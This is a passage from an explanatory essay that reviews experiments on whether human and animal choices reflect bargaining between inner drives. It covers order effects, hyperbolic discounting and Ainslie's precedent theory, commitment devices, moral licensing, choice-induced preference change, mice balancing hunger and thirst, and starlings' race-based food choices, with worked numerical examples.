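The researchers fitted a model to the choices and response times of the 98 people who chose between certain sums and lotteries. The model allowed each question to influence the answer to the next. They used it to simulate new choices and re-estimated α from them. The new estimate was typically about 14 per cent lower than the original. Someone with an original estimate of 1.10, who seemed to like risk, would have a new estimate of about 0.94 and seem to dislike it. Everyone whose classification changed moved in this direction.

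That is weaker evidence than an experiment that gave two groups the same questions in different orders. Here the classifications changed because the analysis changed. The estimates also compare simulated choices with real ones, so some of the difference may come from flaws in the simulation unrelated to order.

The people who chose between gambles picked the one with the higher expected value 71 per cent of the time when the gap between the options had widened since the previous question, and 64 per cent when it had narrowed. But a gap that has just widened is usually wide, and wide gaps make questions easier. The two percentages could therefore differ even if each question had no influence on the next.

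Results are mixed when models account for the difficulty of the current question. Using choices alone, Banavar and Bornstein found reliable effects of the previous question in only 7 per cent of the people who chose between gambles, and no clear evidence either way in the other two groups. When they included response times, nearly everyone who chose between money now and later showed an effect. Among the people who chose between lotteries, 80 per cent showed an effect when the difference in expected value between the options had increased, but only 5 per cent did when the odds had become more uncertain. The previous question may affect how people deliberate more often than it changes what they choose.

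The researchers suggest that people may judge amounts relative to those they have just seen. A single chooser could do this, and her attitude to risk would then seem to depend on the order of the questions. An experimenter could test for this effect by randomly assigning people to two orders of the same questions and estimating α in the same way for both. The experimenter could also put unrelated tasks between the questions, which Banavar and Bornstein suggest might clear the earlier question from working memory. If α still differed between the two orders, a lasting anchor or a conflict between drives would become more plausible.

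### When taste and health enter a food choice

People choosing food may notice that chocolate is tasty before they consider whether it is healthy. Nicolette Sullivan and colleagues measured this delay in 2015 by recording how people moved a computer mouse towards one of two foods. They estimated when differences in taste and health each began to bend the mouse's path. On average, taste affected the path about 195 milliseconds before health did. Differences in this timing explained 13 to 39 per cent of the variation in how much self-control people showed.

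A delay of a fifth of a second can matter if people add up evidence and stop as soon as they have enough. Suppose the guest is choosing between chocolate and an apple, and her choice depends on a single decision value. As she considers them, taste raises the value by 4 units a second and health lowers it by 6. She takes the chocolate if the value reaches 2 and the apple if it reaches −2.

| When the attributes start to count | What happens to the decision value | Choice |
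|---|---|---|
| Both at once | Falls by 2 a second | Apple, after 1 second |
| Taste 0.2 seconds before health | Rises to 0.8, then falls by 2 a second | Apple, after 1.6 seconds |
| Taste 0.6 seconds before health | Reaches 2 before health counts | Chocolate, after 0.5 seconds |

Health has the greater weight throughout, but she still takes the chocolate if taste has a long enough head start. In a real choice the value would also fluctuate at random, so even the shorter head start would make chocolate more likely. The host could create an order effect by showing her each snack's photograph before its nutrition label on Monday and after it on Tuesday.

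The effect depends on how soon she stops. Suppose she is more careful and waits for the value to reach 4 or −4. If taste has a head start of 0.6 seconds, the value rises to 2.4 and then falls to −4, so she takes the apple after 3.8 seconds. A host who made her wait before answering might therefore weaken the order effect without changing what she likes.

Sullivan and colleagues measured the timing but didn't control it, so some other difference between people might explain both the timing and the self-control. In 2020, Silvia Maier and colleagues analyzed data from four experiments with a model that estimates separately when an attribute starts to count and how much it counts. Experiments that directed people's attention or stimulated their brains with weak electric currents showed that the two can change independently. An experimenter who ignores the timing might therefore conclude that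 someone doesn't care about her health when she only considers it late.

### Could a query be a drive speaking?

Someone who believes in inner conflict could accept these results but interpret them differently. When a person asks herself why she should have a gift certificate now, her reasons may come from an impatient drive. Reversing the queries would let a patient drive supply reasons first. Likewise, the drive for taste might react quickly and the drive for health slowly.

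This reply is worth taking seriously, because query theory describes a sequence of questions that different parts of a person could be asking. But the impatient drive can't simply be faster, because people who already had a certificate coming later tended to think first of reasons for waiting. The reply also has to assume that whichever drive favors the status quo raises its reasons first, perhaps because it has something to defend. That is plausible, and resembles the earlier case in which a drive holds out for better terms because it likes the fallback.

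Evidence about emotions counts slightly against the reply. If frightened or hopeful drives produced the arguments about the unusual disease, we might expect people's feelings to predict their choices. Wall and colleagues found that the emotions people reported depended on how the problem was described but weren't related to what they chose. However, a general questionnaire about feelings may be too crude to detect a drive, and the emotional tone of people's arguments did change with the description.

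Several experiments could separate the two readings more directly:

- **Keep the reasons in view.** The guest could write down her reasons for both snacks and then read the full list before choosing. If the order effect comes from reasons she can no longer recall, it should shrink or disappear. An advantage that a drive gained by speaking first might survive. So might an effect of attention, which means that survival alone wouldn't prove that she has several drives.
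- **Pay for reasons.** The host could offer a small payment for every good reason on the second list. If a drive is unwilling to argue for the other side, payment should produce many more reasons. If the first list has made the others hard to recall, payment should help much less.
- **Practise without a choice.** Before she knows that she will have to choose, the guest could memorize reasons for both snacks and practise recalling only those for chocolate. If this shifts her later choice as much as an ordinary query does, interference in memory is enough. A drive would have had no decision to influence during the practice, although the words might still have made her want chocolate.

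In another test, the host could show the nutrition label at a fixed moment but vary how long the guest must wait before taking a snack. If she adds up evidence, a late label should matter more when she has longer to consider it. A veto keeps things as they are, so to test for one, she would have to be holding the apple when the host offered the chocolate. A health drive with a veto could then block the exchange as soon as she understood the label, and further waiting would make no difference.

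Even if queries turned out to be drives, the experiments so far would show one drive crowding out another's arguments, not the two making a deal. To test for a deal, the host could announce two choices together, one about chocolate and one about going to bed early, and tell some guests after the first choice that the second had been cancelled. If drives trade, a health drive that gave way on the chocolate should try to take back its concession when it learns it will get nothing in return. The guests would therefore have to be able to change their first choice. The host would also have to check that they didn't want an early night merely because they had eaten chocolate.

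## Experiments on earlier choices and commitments

Drives that are active at the same time would make the deal over chocolate and an early night. George Ainslie's theory, the most developed account of inner bargaining, concerns a person's selves at different times. Schelling's alternating selves have trouble bargaining because they are never present together. Ainslie argues that they don't need to meet, because each self can see what earlier ones chose and treat it as a precedent. If he is right, an earlier choice can affect a later one through a kind of tacit agreement. But the earlier choice may also affect the later one by changing what a single chooser feels, remembers or believes about herself.

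### Why successive selves disagree

Someone who discounts exponentially takes the same proportion off a reward's value for every extra day of delay. Two rewards then keep the same relative value as they approach, so she never changes her mind merely because time has passed. Ainslie (2003), in *A Selectionist Model of the Ego*, reviews experiments in which people and animals instead discounted hyperbolically. Value fell steeply over short delays and slowly over long ones, following the formula

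V = A / (1 + kD),

where A is the amount of the reward, D is the delay and k measures impatience.

Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, give an example in which k is 0.003 a day. A woman can have $500 now or $1,000 in a year. To her, the $1,000 is worth 1,000/(1 + 0.003 × 365) today, or about $477, so she takes the $500. If both payments were a year further off, the $500 would be worth $239 and the $1,000 would be worth $313, so she would plan to wait. About 32 days before the smaller payment is due, she would start to prefer it, although she has learned nothing new.

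Ann and Ben's plans reversed in the same way, although each of them discounted exponentially. Hyperbolic discounting in one person might therefore come from averaging patient and impatient drives. Ainslie instead treats hyperbolic discounting as a basic property of how people and animals respond to reward, and the conflict between selves as its result.

### A truce based on precedents

Suppose the woman will face the same choice three times, now and in each of the next two years. The table gives the total value she places today on all the payments she will receive.

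| Present choice | She waits both later times | She takes $500 both later times |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for $1,000 | $1,024 | $873 |
| Take $500 | $1,047 | $895 |

Her present self gains about $23 by taking the $500, whatever she does later. But her later selves will face the same temptation, and if all of them give in, the series is worth $895 to her today instead of $1,024. This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but all of them do worse if they all defect than if they all cooperate.

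Waiting now costs the woman's present self $23, and having both later selves wait is worth $151 to her. She should therefore wait if doing so raises the chance of both waiting by more than 15 percentage points. In Ainslie's theory, will-power consists of such calculations, though people needn't make them consciously. A lapse lowers her confidence that she will wait in future, so her next self has less to lose by giving in.

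At a conference in 2003, Ainslie illustrated this with an imaginary game show. Members of the audience take turns to say "cooperate" or "defect". Defecting earns the speaker a euro, while cooperating earns ten cents for everyone present, and the game stops at an unpredictable point after at least twenty turns. A player gains by cooperating only if her example leads more than nine later players to cooperate instead of defecting. Nobody plays twice, so nobody can punish a defector directly, but a defection can discourage everyone who follows from cooperating. When Ainslie and two colleagues tried the game for real money with recovering addicts, social pressure mattered more than the payments.

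Ainslie and Monterosso support the theory with a thought experiment in *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does today, so refusing a cigarette now seems pointless. If the angel says instead that she will never smoke again after today, one last cigarette seems harmless. Refusing seems worthwhile only while her later choices are open, so Ainslie and Monterosso conclude that today's choice matters as a precedent.

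The conclusion doesn't quite follow. If the smoker's future is open, a cigarette today might also strengthen tomorrow's craving. That would give her a reason to refuse even if today's choice set no precedent, and that reason too would disappear once the angel had fixed her future.

A case without cravings fits the theory better. The economist Richard Thaler described winning $300 on football and thinking it absurd to invest the money for an extra $20 a year. Ainslie (2015) suggests that people can spend a windfall freely because doing so sets no precedent for spending their salaries. Treating the windfall as a special case leaves intact what he calls a "tacit self-enforcing contract" with their future selves.

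The theory also predicts an order effect. Suppose the guest has given up chocolate, and the host offers her a plain biscuit with a little chocolate on one day and an excellent chocolate cake on another. If the biscuit comes first, she may refuse it and then have a record worth protecting when the cake arrives. If the cake comes first, she may give in and see less point in refusing the biscuit. Monterosso, Ainslie and others gave people in a two-player game false reports of their partner's moves. Reported defections did more lasting damage than reported cooperative moves could repair. If a person's successive selves respond to each other similarly, an early lapse should be especially harmful.

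Whether any of this is bargaining depends on how much a prediction can count as a threat. Ainslie acknowledges that later selves can't reward or punish earlier ones. The present self only predicts how later selves will react to what it does. A woman who wanted to know how strong her will was might take a lapse as evidence that it was weak and give up, even if she had made no agreement with her later selves. In 2004, the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole modelled personal rules in much this way, with people learning about their own will-power from their past behaviour.

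### Choosing several rewards at once

If precedents work by making a person think of many choices together, an experimenter can test part of the theory by combining the choices. Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello did this in 2001 with college students, who chose between a smaller amount of money immediately and a larger amount a week later. Some chose separately on five occasions, a week apart. Others made a single choice that settled all five. A third group chose separately, but the researchers suggested that their present choice might indicate their later ones. Another experiment used pizza instead of money.

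Students who made one choice for all five weeks picked the larger, later reward more often. The suggestion had a weaker effect, which Stein and Madden describe as statistically significant for pizza but not for money.

Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, ran a similar experiment with eight rats. One lever delivered between 25 and 150 microlitres of sugar water immediately, and the other delivered 150 microlitres after three seconds. Each press delivered the chosen reward once in some sessions and three times in a row in others, with the same delay each time. Over 72 sessions, the rats chose the delayed reward more often when each press delivered three rewards. The difference was clearest when the immediate reward was an intermediate amount, so that neither lever was far better.

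Rats presumably don't think about precedents, and they don't need to. The next table uses Stein and Madden's example to compare hyperbolic and exponential discounting. The exponential rate is set so that $1,000 in a year is worth $477 today under both.

| Choice | Hyperbolic: $500 sooner | Hyperbolic: $1,000 later | Exponential: $500 sooner | Exponential: $1,000 later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $500.0 | $477.3 | $500.0 | $477.3 |
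| In one year | $238.7 | $313.5 | $238.7 | $227.8 |
| In two years | $156.7 | $233.4 | $113.9 | $108.8 |
| All three together | $895.4 | $1,024.2 | $852.6 | $813.9 |

Adding up the rewards reverses the hyperbolic discounter's preference, because she prefers to wait in every case except the immediate one. It does not change the preference of the exponential discounter, who values the larger reward about 5 per cent less than the smaller one in every row.

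Summing can therefore explain why people and rats wait longer when one choice determines several rewards. That procedure doesn't require a bargain, because no later self gets a chance to break the agreement.

Stein and Madden tested the explanation more closely with 252 people online, who made hypothetical choices between a total of $500 and a total of $1,000. Each total came in one, three or nine instalments, so larger bundles didn't offer more money. On average, people would wait 266 days for the larger amount when it came as a single payment, and they accepted intervals of 443 days with three instalments and 715 days with nine. Summed hyperbolic discounting predicts about 410 days with three instalments and 650 with nine for someone who would wait 266 days for a single payment.

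The predictions were close to the results, and the differences were not statistically significant. But people varied so much that the researchers couldn't show that the two were equivalent. The order of the conditions also mattered. People who started with nine instalments were more willing to wait overall than people who started with one. Summing doesn't predict this, though anchoring might explain it.

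The suggestion in Kirby and Guastello's experiments bears more directly on bargaining, because students who received it remained free to choose differently the next week. Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues, in *The relationship between addiction and reward bundling*, used the same conditions with undergraduates in Cape Town. Both the suggestion and the single choice made smokers more patient, but neither affected non-smokers. The difference is puzzling if summing hyperbolic values is a basic feature of choice. Non-smokers may have been unaffected because they already thought of the choices as a series.

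Even a reliable effect of suggestion wouldn't show that selves had reached a truce. If a woman believes that taking $500 now means taking it every time, she can add up the two series of rewards just as she would if someone had tied the choices together. She may also take the suggestion as a hint about what the experimenter wants. To narrow the possibilities, an experimenter could run a laboratory version of the angel, giving everyone the suggestion and then telling half of them that a computer would make their remaining choices. If the suggestion worked only for people who still had choices to make, that would indicate that they cared about influencing those choices, but a single chooser who expects to learn from her own behaviour could care about that too. Ainslie and Monterosso themselves call the process "probably impossible to study with controlled experiments".

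### Paying for fewer options

Someone who doesn't trust her later selves can restrict their options. Hyperbolic discounting predicts that she will sometimes want to, since she prefers a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one while both are still distant. In a 1974 experiment by Ainslie, some pigeons that always took a small, immediate portion of food over a larger, delayed one learned to peck a key beforehand, which kept the small portion from becoming available.

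People also choose such restrictions. In a field experiment published in 2006, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered 710 randomly selected customers of a bank in the Philippines a savings account that they couldn't draw on until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. Although the account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, 202 customers, or 28 per cent, opened it. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among customers offered the account than in the control group.

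The customers gave up emergency access to their money for no extra interest. This is hard to explain if a person expects to act on her present preferences and nobody else has a claim on her savings. Women who were more impatient about immediate rewards than about distant ones were also more likely to open an account, as one would expect if they foresaw that their preferences would reverse. But a locked account may also protect savings from relatives, so opening one could reflect conflict within a family rather than within a person.

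Some demand for commitment may also be a mistake. In a 2022 study of 1,248 gym members, Mariana Carrera and colleagues offered contracts that rewarded people for going to the gym more often and contracts that rewarded them for going less often. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often, though few people can need both. The researchers attribute some of the demand to noise in how people valued the contracts. An experimenter who offered only contracts to go more often would have mistaken that noise for inner conflict.

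A wish for fewer options can also be genuine without coming from a rival self. In 2001, the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed that a person has one fixed ranking of menus and dislikes resisting temptation. If u measures how good an option is apart from temptation, and v measures how tempting it is, the value of a menu A is

U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max[v(y)],

where x and y can each be any option on the menu. She picks the option with the highest u + v. The value of the menu is that option's u, minus the difference between the strongest temptation available and the temptation of what she picks.

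Suppose the apple has a u of 6 and a v of 1, while chocolate has a u of 3 and a v of 3.

| Tray | What the guest picks | Cost of resisting | Value of the tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple only | Apple | 0 | 6 |
| Chocolate only | Chocolate | 0 | 3 |
| Both | Apple | 2 | 4 |

She would give up as much as 2 units of value to have the chocolate taken off the tray, even though she wouldn't eat it. If the chocolate were more tempting, with a v of 5, she would eat it when she saw both. The host could then produce an order effect. With the same ranking of trays, she would request the apple alone if he asked in the morning what to put on the tray, but take the chocolate if he brought both and asked her to choose.

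Schelling's hotel guest who pays for a room without a television fits both this model and a story of two selves equally well. Someone who believes in drives could call u and v two drives. The choices are compatible with that description but don't require it, and the formula doesn't include any exchange between u and v.

The models make different predictions about people who expect to resist temptation. If commitment is only a way to stop a later self from reversing a choice, someone who expects to resist anyway has no reason to want it. To test this, Séverine Toussaert gave people a tedious task and tempted them with the chance to read a story while they did it, in an experiment published in 2018. Between a quarter and a third ranked the options as people who find self-control effortful should: they preferred not to have the story available, even though they expected not to read it. When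 some of them did face the temptation, nearly all resisted. Fear of a later reversal therefore can't be the only reason people want fewer options.

Commitment is weak evidence of internal bargaining. Ainslie and Monterosso point out that it removes the need for willpower, which in their theory is where the bargaining takes place. A woman whose selves could rely on an agreement with each other would have less reason to restrict access to her savings.

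### Indulgence before and after virtue

Precedents should make people's choices more alike over time. Other experiments seem to find the opposite pattern, called licensing, in which a virtuous choice makes a later indulgent one more likely. In 2006, Uzma Khan and Ravi Dhar reported that people who first imagined volunteering were more likely to choose a luxury, such as designer jeans, over something practical, such as a vacuum cleaner. They suggested that imagining the good deed improved people's opinion of themselves, so choosing a luxury hurt that opinion less.

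This looks rather like vote trading, with a virtuous drive getting its way first and an indulgent drive next. But a single chooser balancing pleasure and self-image would behave the same way if each further good deed improved her self-image by less than the one before.

The moral licensing effect is uncertain. In 2015, Irene Blanken, Niels van de Ven and Marcel Zeelenberg combined 91 studies of it, most of them about good and bad deeds rather than luxuries, and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. In 2019, Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. One method reduced the estimate to 0.18, and another to −0.05, which was indistinguishable from zero.

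Preregistered replications have also cast doubt on one of the best-known results, that people gave less to charity after writing about their own good qualities. Blanken and colleagues tried to replicate the research behind it three times, with 105, 150 and 940 people, and failed each time. They concluded that this way of inducing licensing was unlikely to work, which leaves open whether other ways do.

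People can also indulge first and leave virtue for later. Khan and Dhar (2007), in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, asked 80 undergraduates to choose a free film rental. Half of the films were highbrow and half were lowbrow, and a separate group of students had rated the lowbrow ones as more of a vice. Some of the undergraduates expected to make only one choice, while others believed they would choose another film the following week. Of those expecting one choice, 57.5 per cent took a lowbrow film, compared with 80 per cent of those expecting two.

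This seems to contradict the bundling experiments, in which thinking about a series increased patience. The results may differ because people expected different things of themselves. Kirby and Guastello's students either had to make the same choice every week or were told that they probably would. Khan and Dhar's students could tell themselves that they would watch something improving next time. In further experiments, Khan and Dhar found that such predictions were too optimistic, that people felt less guilty in advance about a vice when another choice would follow, and that changing people's beliefs about the later choice affected what they chose now.

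The first experiment is small, and the gap between the groups is nine students. A taste for variety could also explain the gap if people like to have the fun film first. Khan and Dhar argue against this explanation because people who only wanted variety should choose a highbrow film next, and the later choices in a further experiment didn't fit that pattern.

The result is hard to explain with a simple theory of internal bargaining. If a virtuous drive gives way today in return for control next week, it seems to accept promises that the indulgent drive doesn't keep. One could call this a bad bargain between the selves, but if everyone had waited, one could have called it a good one. Ainslie's theory can account for both results by supposing that people do or don't see today's choice as a precedent. An experimenter therefore needs to measure that belief before the choice, because otherwise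 the theory can explain either result.

### Choices that change later preferences

An earlier choice may also change how much a person likes the options. Arad tested this in *Past Decisions Do Affect Future Choices* (2012) by asking students in Israel which of several imaginary women was best suited to adopt a five-year-old orphan. Candidate A was extremely intelligent and already raising two children, but worked long hours. Candidate B was very rich and healthy, but sometimes travelled for work. Candidate C was very warm, but had a below-average income. The choice was hard because each woman had good and bad points.

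Arad randomly assigned 136 students to choose first between A and B, and then among A, B and C. Another 120 chose among all three from the start. Of the students who saw all three at once, 46.7 per cent chose C, compared with 32.4 per cent of those who had already chosen between A and B. The difference is 14 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12 points.

Everyone chose from the same three candidates with the same information. As with the watches and toasters, new noise in each comparison therefore can't explain the difference. In each group, about seven in ten students preferred A to B, and C lost support among those who preferred A and among those who preferred B.

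Arad concludes that choosing a candidate made that candidate more attractive to the chooser. In a second experiment, with 261 people, those who had just chosen a candidate rated her characteristics more favourably, and considered her strong points more important, than people who gave their ratings first and then chose the same candidate. But in the first experiment, the students who chose twice had also read about A and B before they saw C, so familiarity alone might have helped A and B. A third group that read about A and B first, without choosing between them, would separate the two explanations.

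Arad's design avoids a statistical error in many earlier studies. In the free-choice paradigm, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually goes up and the rejected item's goes down. Psychologists took this as evidence that choosing changes preferences, but in 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen proved that the ratings can spread apart this way even if preferences never change.

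Suppose the guest likes one of two snacks at 6 and the other at 4, but her first ratings are imprecise and she gives both a 5. She then chooses the snack she prefers three times in four. If her second ratings are accurate on average, the chosen snack will average 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 4 = 5.5, and the rejected one will average 4.5. The ratings have moved a point apart, though she likes both snacks as much as before, because her choice reflected a preference that her first ratings didn't capture.

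The same problem affects studies that use choices instead of ratings. In a 2007 experiment that Arad describes, children and capuchin monkeys chose between two items, A and B, that they seemed to like about equally. Those who chose A then chose between B and a third item, C. Most took C, as if rejecting B had made it less attractive. But anyone who prefers A to B must rank the three items A-B-C, A-C-B or C-A-B. If these rankings are equally likely, two thirds will prefer C to B without any change in their preferences, which is close to the share who took C.

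Chen and Risen also had some people give both sets of ratings before they chose. The ratings still moved apart in favour of the item that people went on to choose, although the choice could not yet have affected them. To show that choosing changes preferences, an experiment has to find a larger shift than this. In 2021, Maya Enisman, Hila Shpitzer and Tali Kleiman combined 43 studies that had controlled for the error and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Choosing therefore seems to change preferences, though the original experiments couldn't show it.

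In 2007, Elie Ofek, Muhamet Yildiz and Ernan Haruvy proposed a model in which working out what something is worth takes effort. A person who has already made a decision can use her memory of it instead of thinking everything through again. This explanation requires neither a drive nor a wish to seem consistent.

For example, suppose each snack is equally likely to be worth 4 or 8 to the guest, and she has to think carefully to find out which. Until then, she expects any snack to be worth 6. She thinks about chocolate and crisps, picks the better one, and later remembers only what she picked. The chosen snack is worth 8 unless both were worth 4, so she should now expect it to be worth 7. The rejected one is worth 4 unless both were worth 8, so she should expect 5 from it. If the host then offers her a snack she has never considered, with an expected worth of 6, she will keep to her earlier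 choice. If he had started with a different pair, she might have kept to something else. The order of the offers matters, but only because thinking takes effort and her memory is incomplete.

If this explanation is right, people who forget a choice shouldn't show its effect. In 2001, Matthew Lieberman and colleagues reported that people with amnesia came to like pictures they had chosen even when they couldn't remember choosing them. That would count against the model, but their experiment used the free-choice paradigm, so the error Chen and Risen identified could account for the result.

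Experiments on choice blindness test the opposite case, in which people remember a choice they never made. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than 26 per cent of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they often gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had. People's stated reasons may therefore be an unreliable guide to the drives behind their choices.

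In a later experiment, published in 2014, the same group had people choose between the faces again. People were more likely to pick a face they had originally rejected if the researchers had led them to believe they had chosen it. If an earlier choice mattered because the winning drive had grown stronger, or had gained a position to defend, the original favourite should have benefited rather than the face people thought they had chosen.

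## Experiments on animals with two needs at once

An experimenter can withhold food, water or both to strengthen a mouse's hunger or thirst by a known amount, which is hard to do with the guest's supposed drives. She can even produce a drive without the bodily need. *Need-based prioritization of behavior* reports that switching on hunger neurons in well-fed male mice drew them away from other mice and towards food, much as a real lack of food did. Hunger and thirst therefore don't have to be inferred from choices, and the main question is how conflicts between them are resolved.

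### Mice between food and water

Aristotle wondered whether someone equally hungry and thirsty would stay stuck halfway between food and water, and later philosophers put a donkey, Buridan's ass, in the same position. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, gave mice this choice hundreds of times. They held each mouse's head still in front of two equally close spouts, one for water and one for liquid food. One smell signalled that both were available, and the mouse's first lick determined which it got. Another smell, used on a third of the trials, signalled that neither was available. They salted the food so that it would do little for thirst and only hungry mice would want it.

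Mice that lacked only food or only water mostly chose what they lacked. The 15 mice that lacked both chose food or water many times in a row, then suddenly switched to the other. They didn't satisfy one need completely before turning to the other, and they didn't alternate regularly to keep the two needs level. Random choices with even odds would have produced runs of two trials on average. The actual runs fitted a constant 6 per cent chance of switching after each choice, which implies an average of about 16 trials.

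The balance of needs affected the odds of a switch, but a mouse's last choice was a better predictor of its next one. Richman and colleagues measured thirst at any moment by how much more water the mouse drank before it was sated, so the measure depends partly on the choices it is meant to explain. Although this probably exaggerates how well need predicts choice, the last choice still predicted better.

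The researchers changed thirst directly by using light to switch on thirst neurons for ten seconds at a time. Hungry mice sometimes switched from food to water and sometimes kept choosing food. The shift to water lasted at least ten seconds after the light went off. Each version of this test used only two mice but included more than 60 periods of stimulation.

The researchers also recorded from hundreds of neurons at once in seven mice. In the second before the smell, when a mouse couldn't know whether anything would be available, about a fifth of the neurons carried information about its next choice. Their combined activity predicted the choice well, whether or not the previous trial had brought a reward, but less well just before a switch. When the researchers stimulated thirst with the spouts out of reach, this activity moved on average towards the pattern that normally preceded a choice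 of water, though in some periods it didn't visibly change.

Richman and colleagues model this activity as a ball moving over a landscape with one well for food and another for water. Hunger deepens the food well and thirst deepens the water well. If x is the ball's position and E(x) is the height of the landscape there, the position changes according to

dx = −a∇E(x) dt + b dW,

where ∇E is the slope, dW is random noise, and a and b determine how much each matters. The slope keeps the ball in its present well, but noise occasionally pushes it over the ridge. The mouse takes whatever corresponds to the ball's position when food and water become available. As the mouse eats, the food well gets shallower and the ball escapes more easily.

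The researchers fitted three numbers to the mice's choices: a, b and the weight of hunger and thirst relative to other needs. Simulated mice then showed similar runs and similarly unpredictable responses to extra thirst. The model also predicts that a mouse is more likely to switch the longer it waits between choices, because the ball has more time to wander. The real mice showed this pattern too, though with much scatter.

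### Inertia, competition or bargaining

In this model, inertia explains why a mouse keeps choosing food when it is equally hungry and thirsty, and competition explains why more thirst makes a switch more likely. The ball's position is a hidden state of the kind Wentworth described. It makes the mouse path-dependent, since the same needs and the same spouts can lead to different choices. It could also produce an order effect. If an experimenter offered only food at first and added water later, the mouse would probably take more food for a while than if water had come first. Richman and colleagues didn't vary the order in this way.

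A fixed switching cost is a less convincing explanation for the runs, because a mouse that switched as soon as its thirst exceeded its hunger by a set amount would have runs of fairly regular length. The effort of moving doesn't explain them either. In another version of the experiment, freely moving mice pressed a lever on one side of a box and collected the reward on the other. They crossed the middle after every reward, and from there food and water were equally easy to get, but they still chose in runs.

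Vetoes also fit these results poorly. If hunger had a veto, a mouse that started with food would eat until it was full, but these mice often switched to water and later came back for more food.

If the drives were trading, thirst might give way during a long run of eating in return for a long run of drinking afterwards. Richman and colleagues found no relation between how much food a mouse took in one run and how much water it took in the next. They were testing whether the salty food made the mice thirsty, but the result also counts against this kind of repayment. It doesn't rule out every bargain, since drives could agree to take turns of unpredictable length. But a drifting state would produce the same turns without any agreement.

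### Which drive controls the timing

In the 1970s, the ethologist David McFarland proposed that one drive might control when an animal acts on another. Suppose a hungry and thirsty dove feeds for ten minutes, drinks for two and feeds again. The drives might be in competition, with the dove switching to water because its thirst had become stronger than its hunger. Or the system that controls feeding might have paused for two minutes, allowing the dove to drink. McFarland called the second case time-sharing.

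To distinguish simple competition from time-sharing, McFarland and his colleagues interrupted the animals. A dove prevented from drinking for the whole two minutes is still thirsty, so under simple competition it should drink as soon as it can. Under time-sharing, it should go back to feeding because the pause is over. Interrupting feeding, the dominant activity, should delay drinking under time-sharing, because the dove has to complete its feeding before the next pause. McFarland and his colleagues reported results consistent with time-sharing in doves and other animals.

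Critics, including Alasdair Houston and Timothy Roper, argued in the early 1980s that such tests couldn't establish time-sharing, because competition could produce similar results. Suppose, for example, that the dove does whichever activity scores higher, and its current activity gets a bonus of 2. Its hunger is 5, so it feeds until its thirst rises above 7, and then starts to drink. When drinking has reduced its thirst to 4, the bonus brings the score for drinking to 6, so it continues. If an interruption then removes the bonus, feeding scores higher, 5 to 4, and the dove goes back to its food. Time-sharing predicts the same return to feeding, but in this example hunger did not control the timing.

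An interruption may also frighten the animal or give its needs time to grow, so an experimenter would have to show that the effect came from the lost turn. Even genuine time-sharing would be closer to domination than to bargaining, because hunger would determine when the dove could drink, with no concession from thirst in return. Shortening the drinking breaks would be a better test of bargaining. If the dove then interrupted its feeding to drink more often, but did not do so when it was equally thirsty for some other reason, the earlier, lower rate of interruption might have depended on getting those breaks.

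### A race between foods

Animals also choose between options that serve the same need, as the rats in the bundling experiment did with sugar water. Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro (2022), in *Testing cognitive models of decision-making*, argue that starlings do this without comparing the options. In the wild, a starling usually meets one item of food at a time and either takes it or moves on. It learns a value for each kind of food from these single encounters, and responds faster to kinds it values more. According to the sequential choice model, when two foods appear together, each triggers its own response process as it would alone, and the bird takes whichever food's process finishes first.

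Suppose a starling takes either 1 or 3 seconds to peck a red key shown alone, and either 2 or 4 seconds to peck a blue key shown alone, with each time equally likely. If both keys light up at once, there are four equally likely combinations of these times.

| Time for red | Time for blue | Key the bird pecks | Observed response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2 seconds | Red | 1 second |
| 1 second | 4 seconds | Red | 1 second |
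| 3 seconds | 2 seconds | Blue | 2 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 4 seconds | Red | 3 seconds |

The bird pecks red three times in four. Its average time for red is 2 seconds when red is alone but 1.67 seconds when it picks red over blue. For blue, the average falls from 3 seconds to 2. The averages fall because slow responses tend to lose the race and so are never observed, which shortens the average more for the key chosen less often. If the bird instead compared the keys before pecking, choosing should take longer than responding to one key.

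In *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2013) tested how well single encounters predict choices. Seven starlings learned that pecking certain symbols brought food after a delay. They saw one symbol at a time, either A (5 seconds) or B (10 seconds) in one set of trials, and either C (10 seconds) or D (20 seconds) in another. The researchers then occasionally showed two symbols together, and predicted the choices by drawing response times at random from the single-symbol trials.

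| Choice | Predicted share for C | Observed share for C |
|---|---|---|
| B (10 seconds) or C (10 seconds) | 70.3% | 69.7% |
| A (5 seconds) or C (10 seconds) | 37.9% | 19.8% |

The first prediction was almost exact, and the second had the right direction but badly underestimated how strongly the birds preferred A. The preference for C over B is odd because both brought the same food after the same delay. The birds remembered the delays correctly, since in trials without food they pecked fastest at about ten seconds for both symbols. C had been the better symbol in its set and B the worse one in its own, and this seems to have affected the value the birds learned for each.

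Monteiro, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik (2020), in *Choosing fast and simply*, tested nine starlings with six options, each a different combination of amount and delay. The faster the birds responded to an option alone, the more often they chose it from a pair. On average, they responded at least as fast when choosing as when they met an option alone, and the gain in speed was largest for the options they seldom chose. Kacelnik and colleagues list four studies that found faster responses in choices and two, including the one with symbols A to D, that found no difference. None of the six found slower responses in choices, which would be expected if animals weighed the options against each other. Kacelnik and colleagues accept that people who compare written descriptions of houses may well weigh them.

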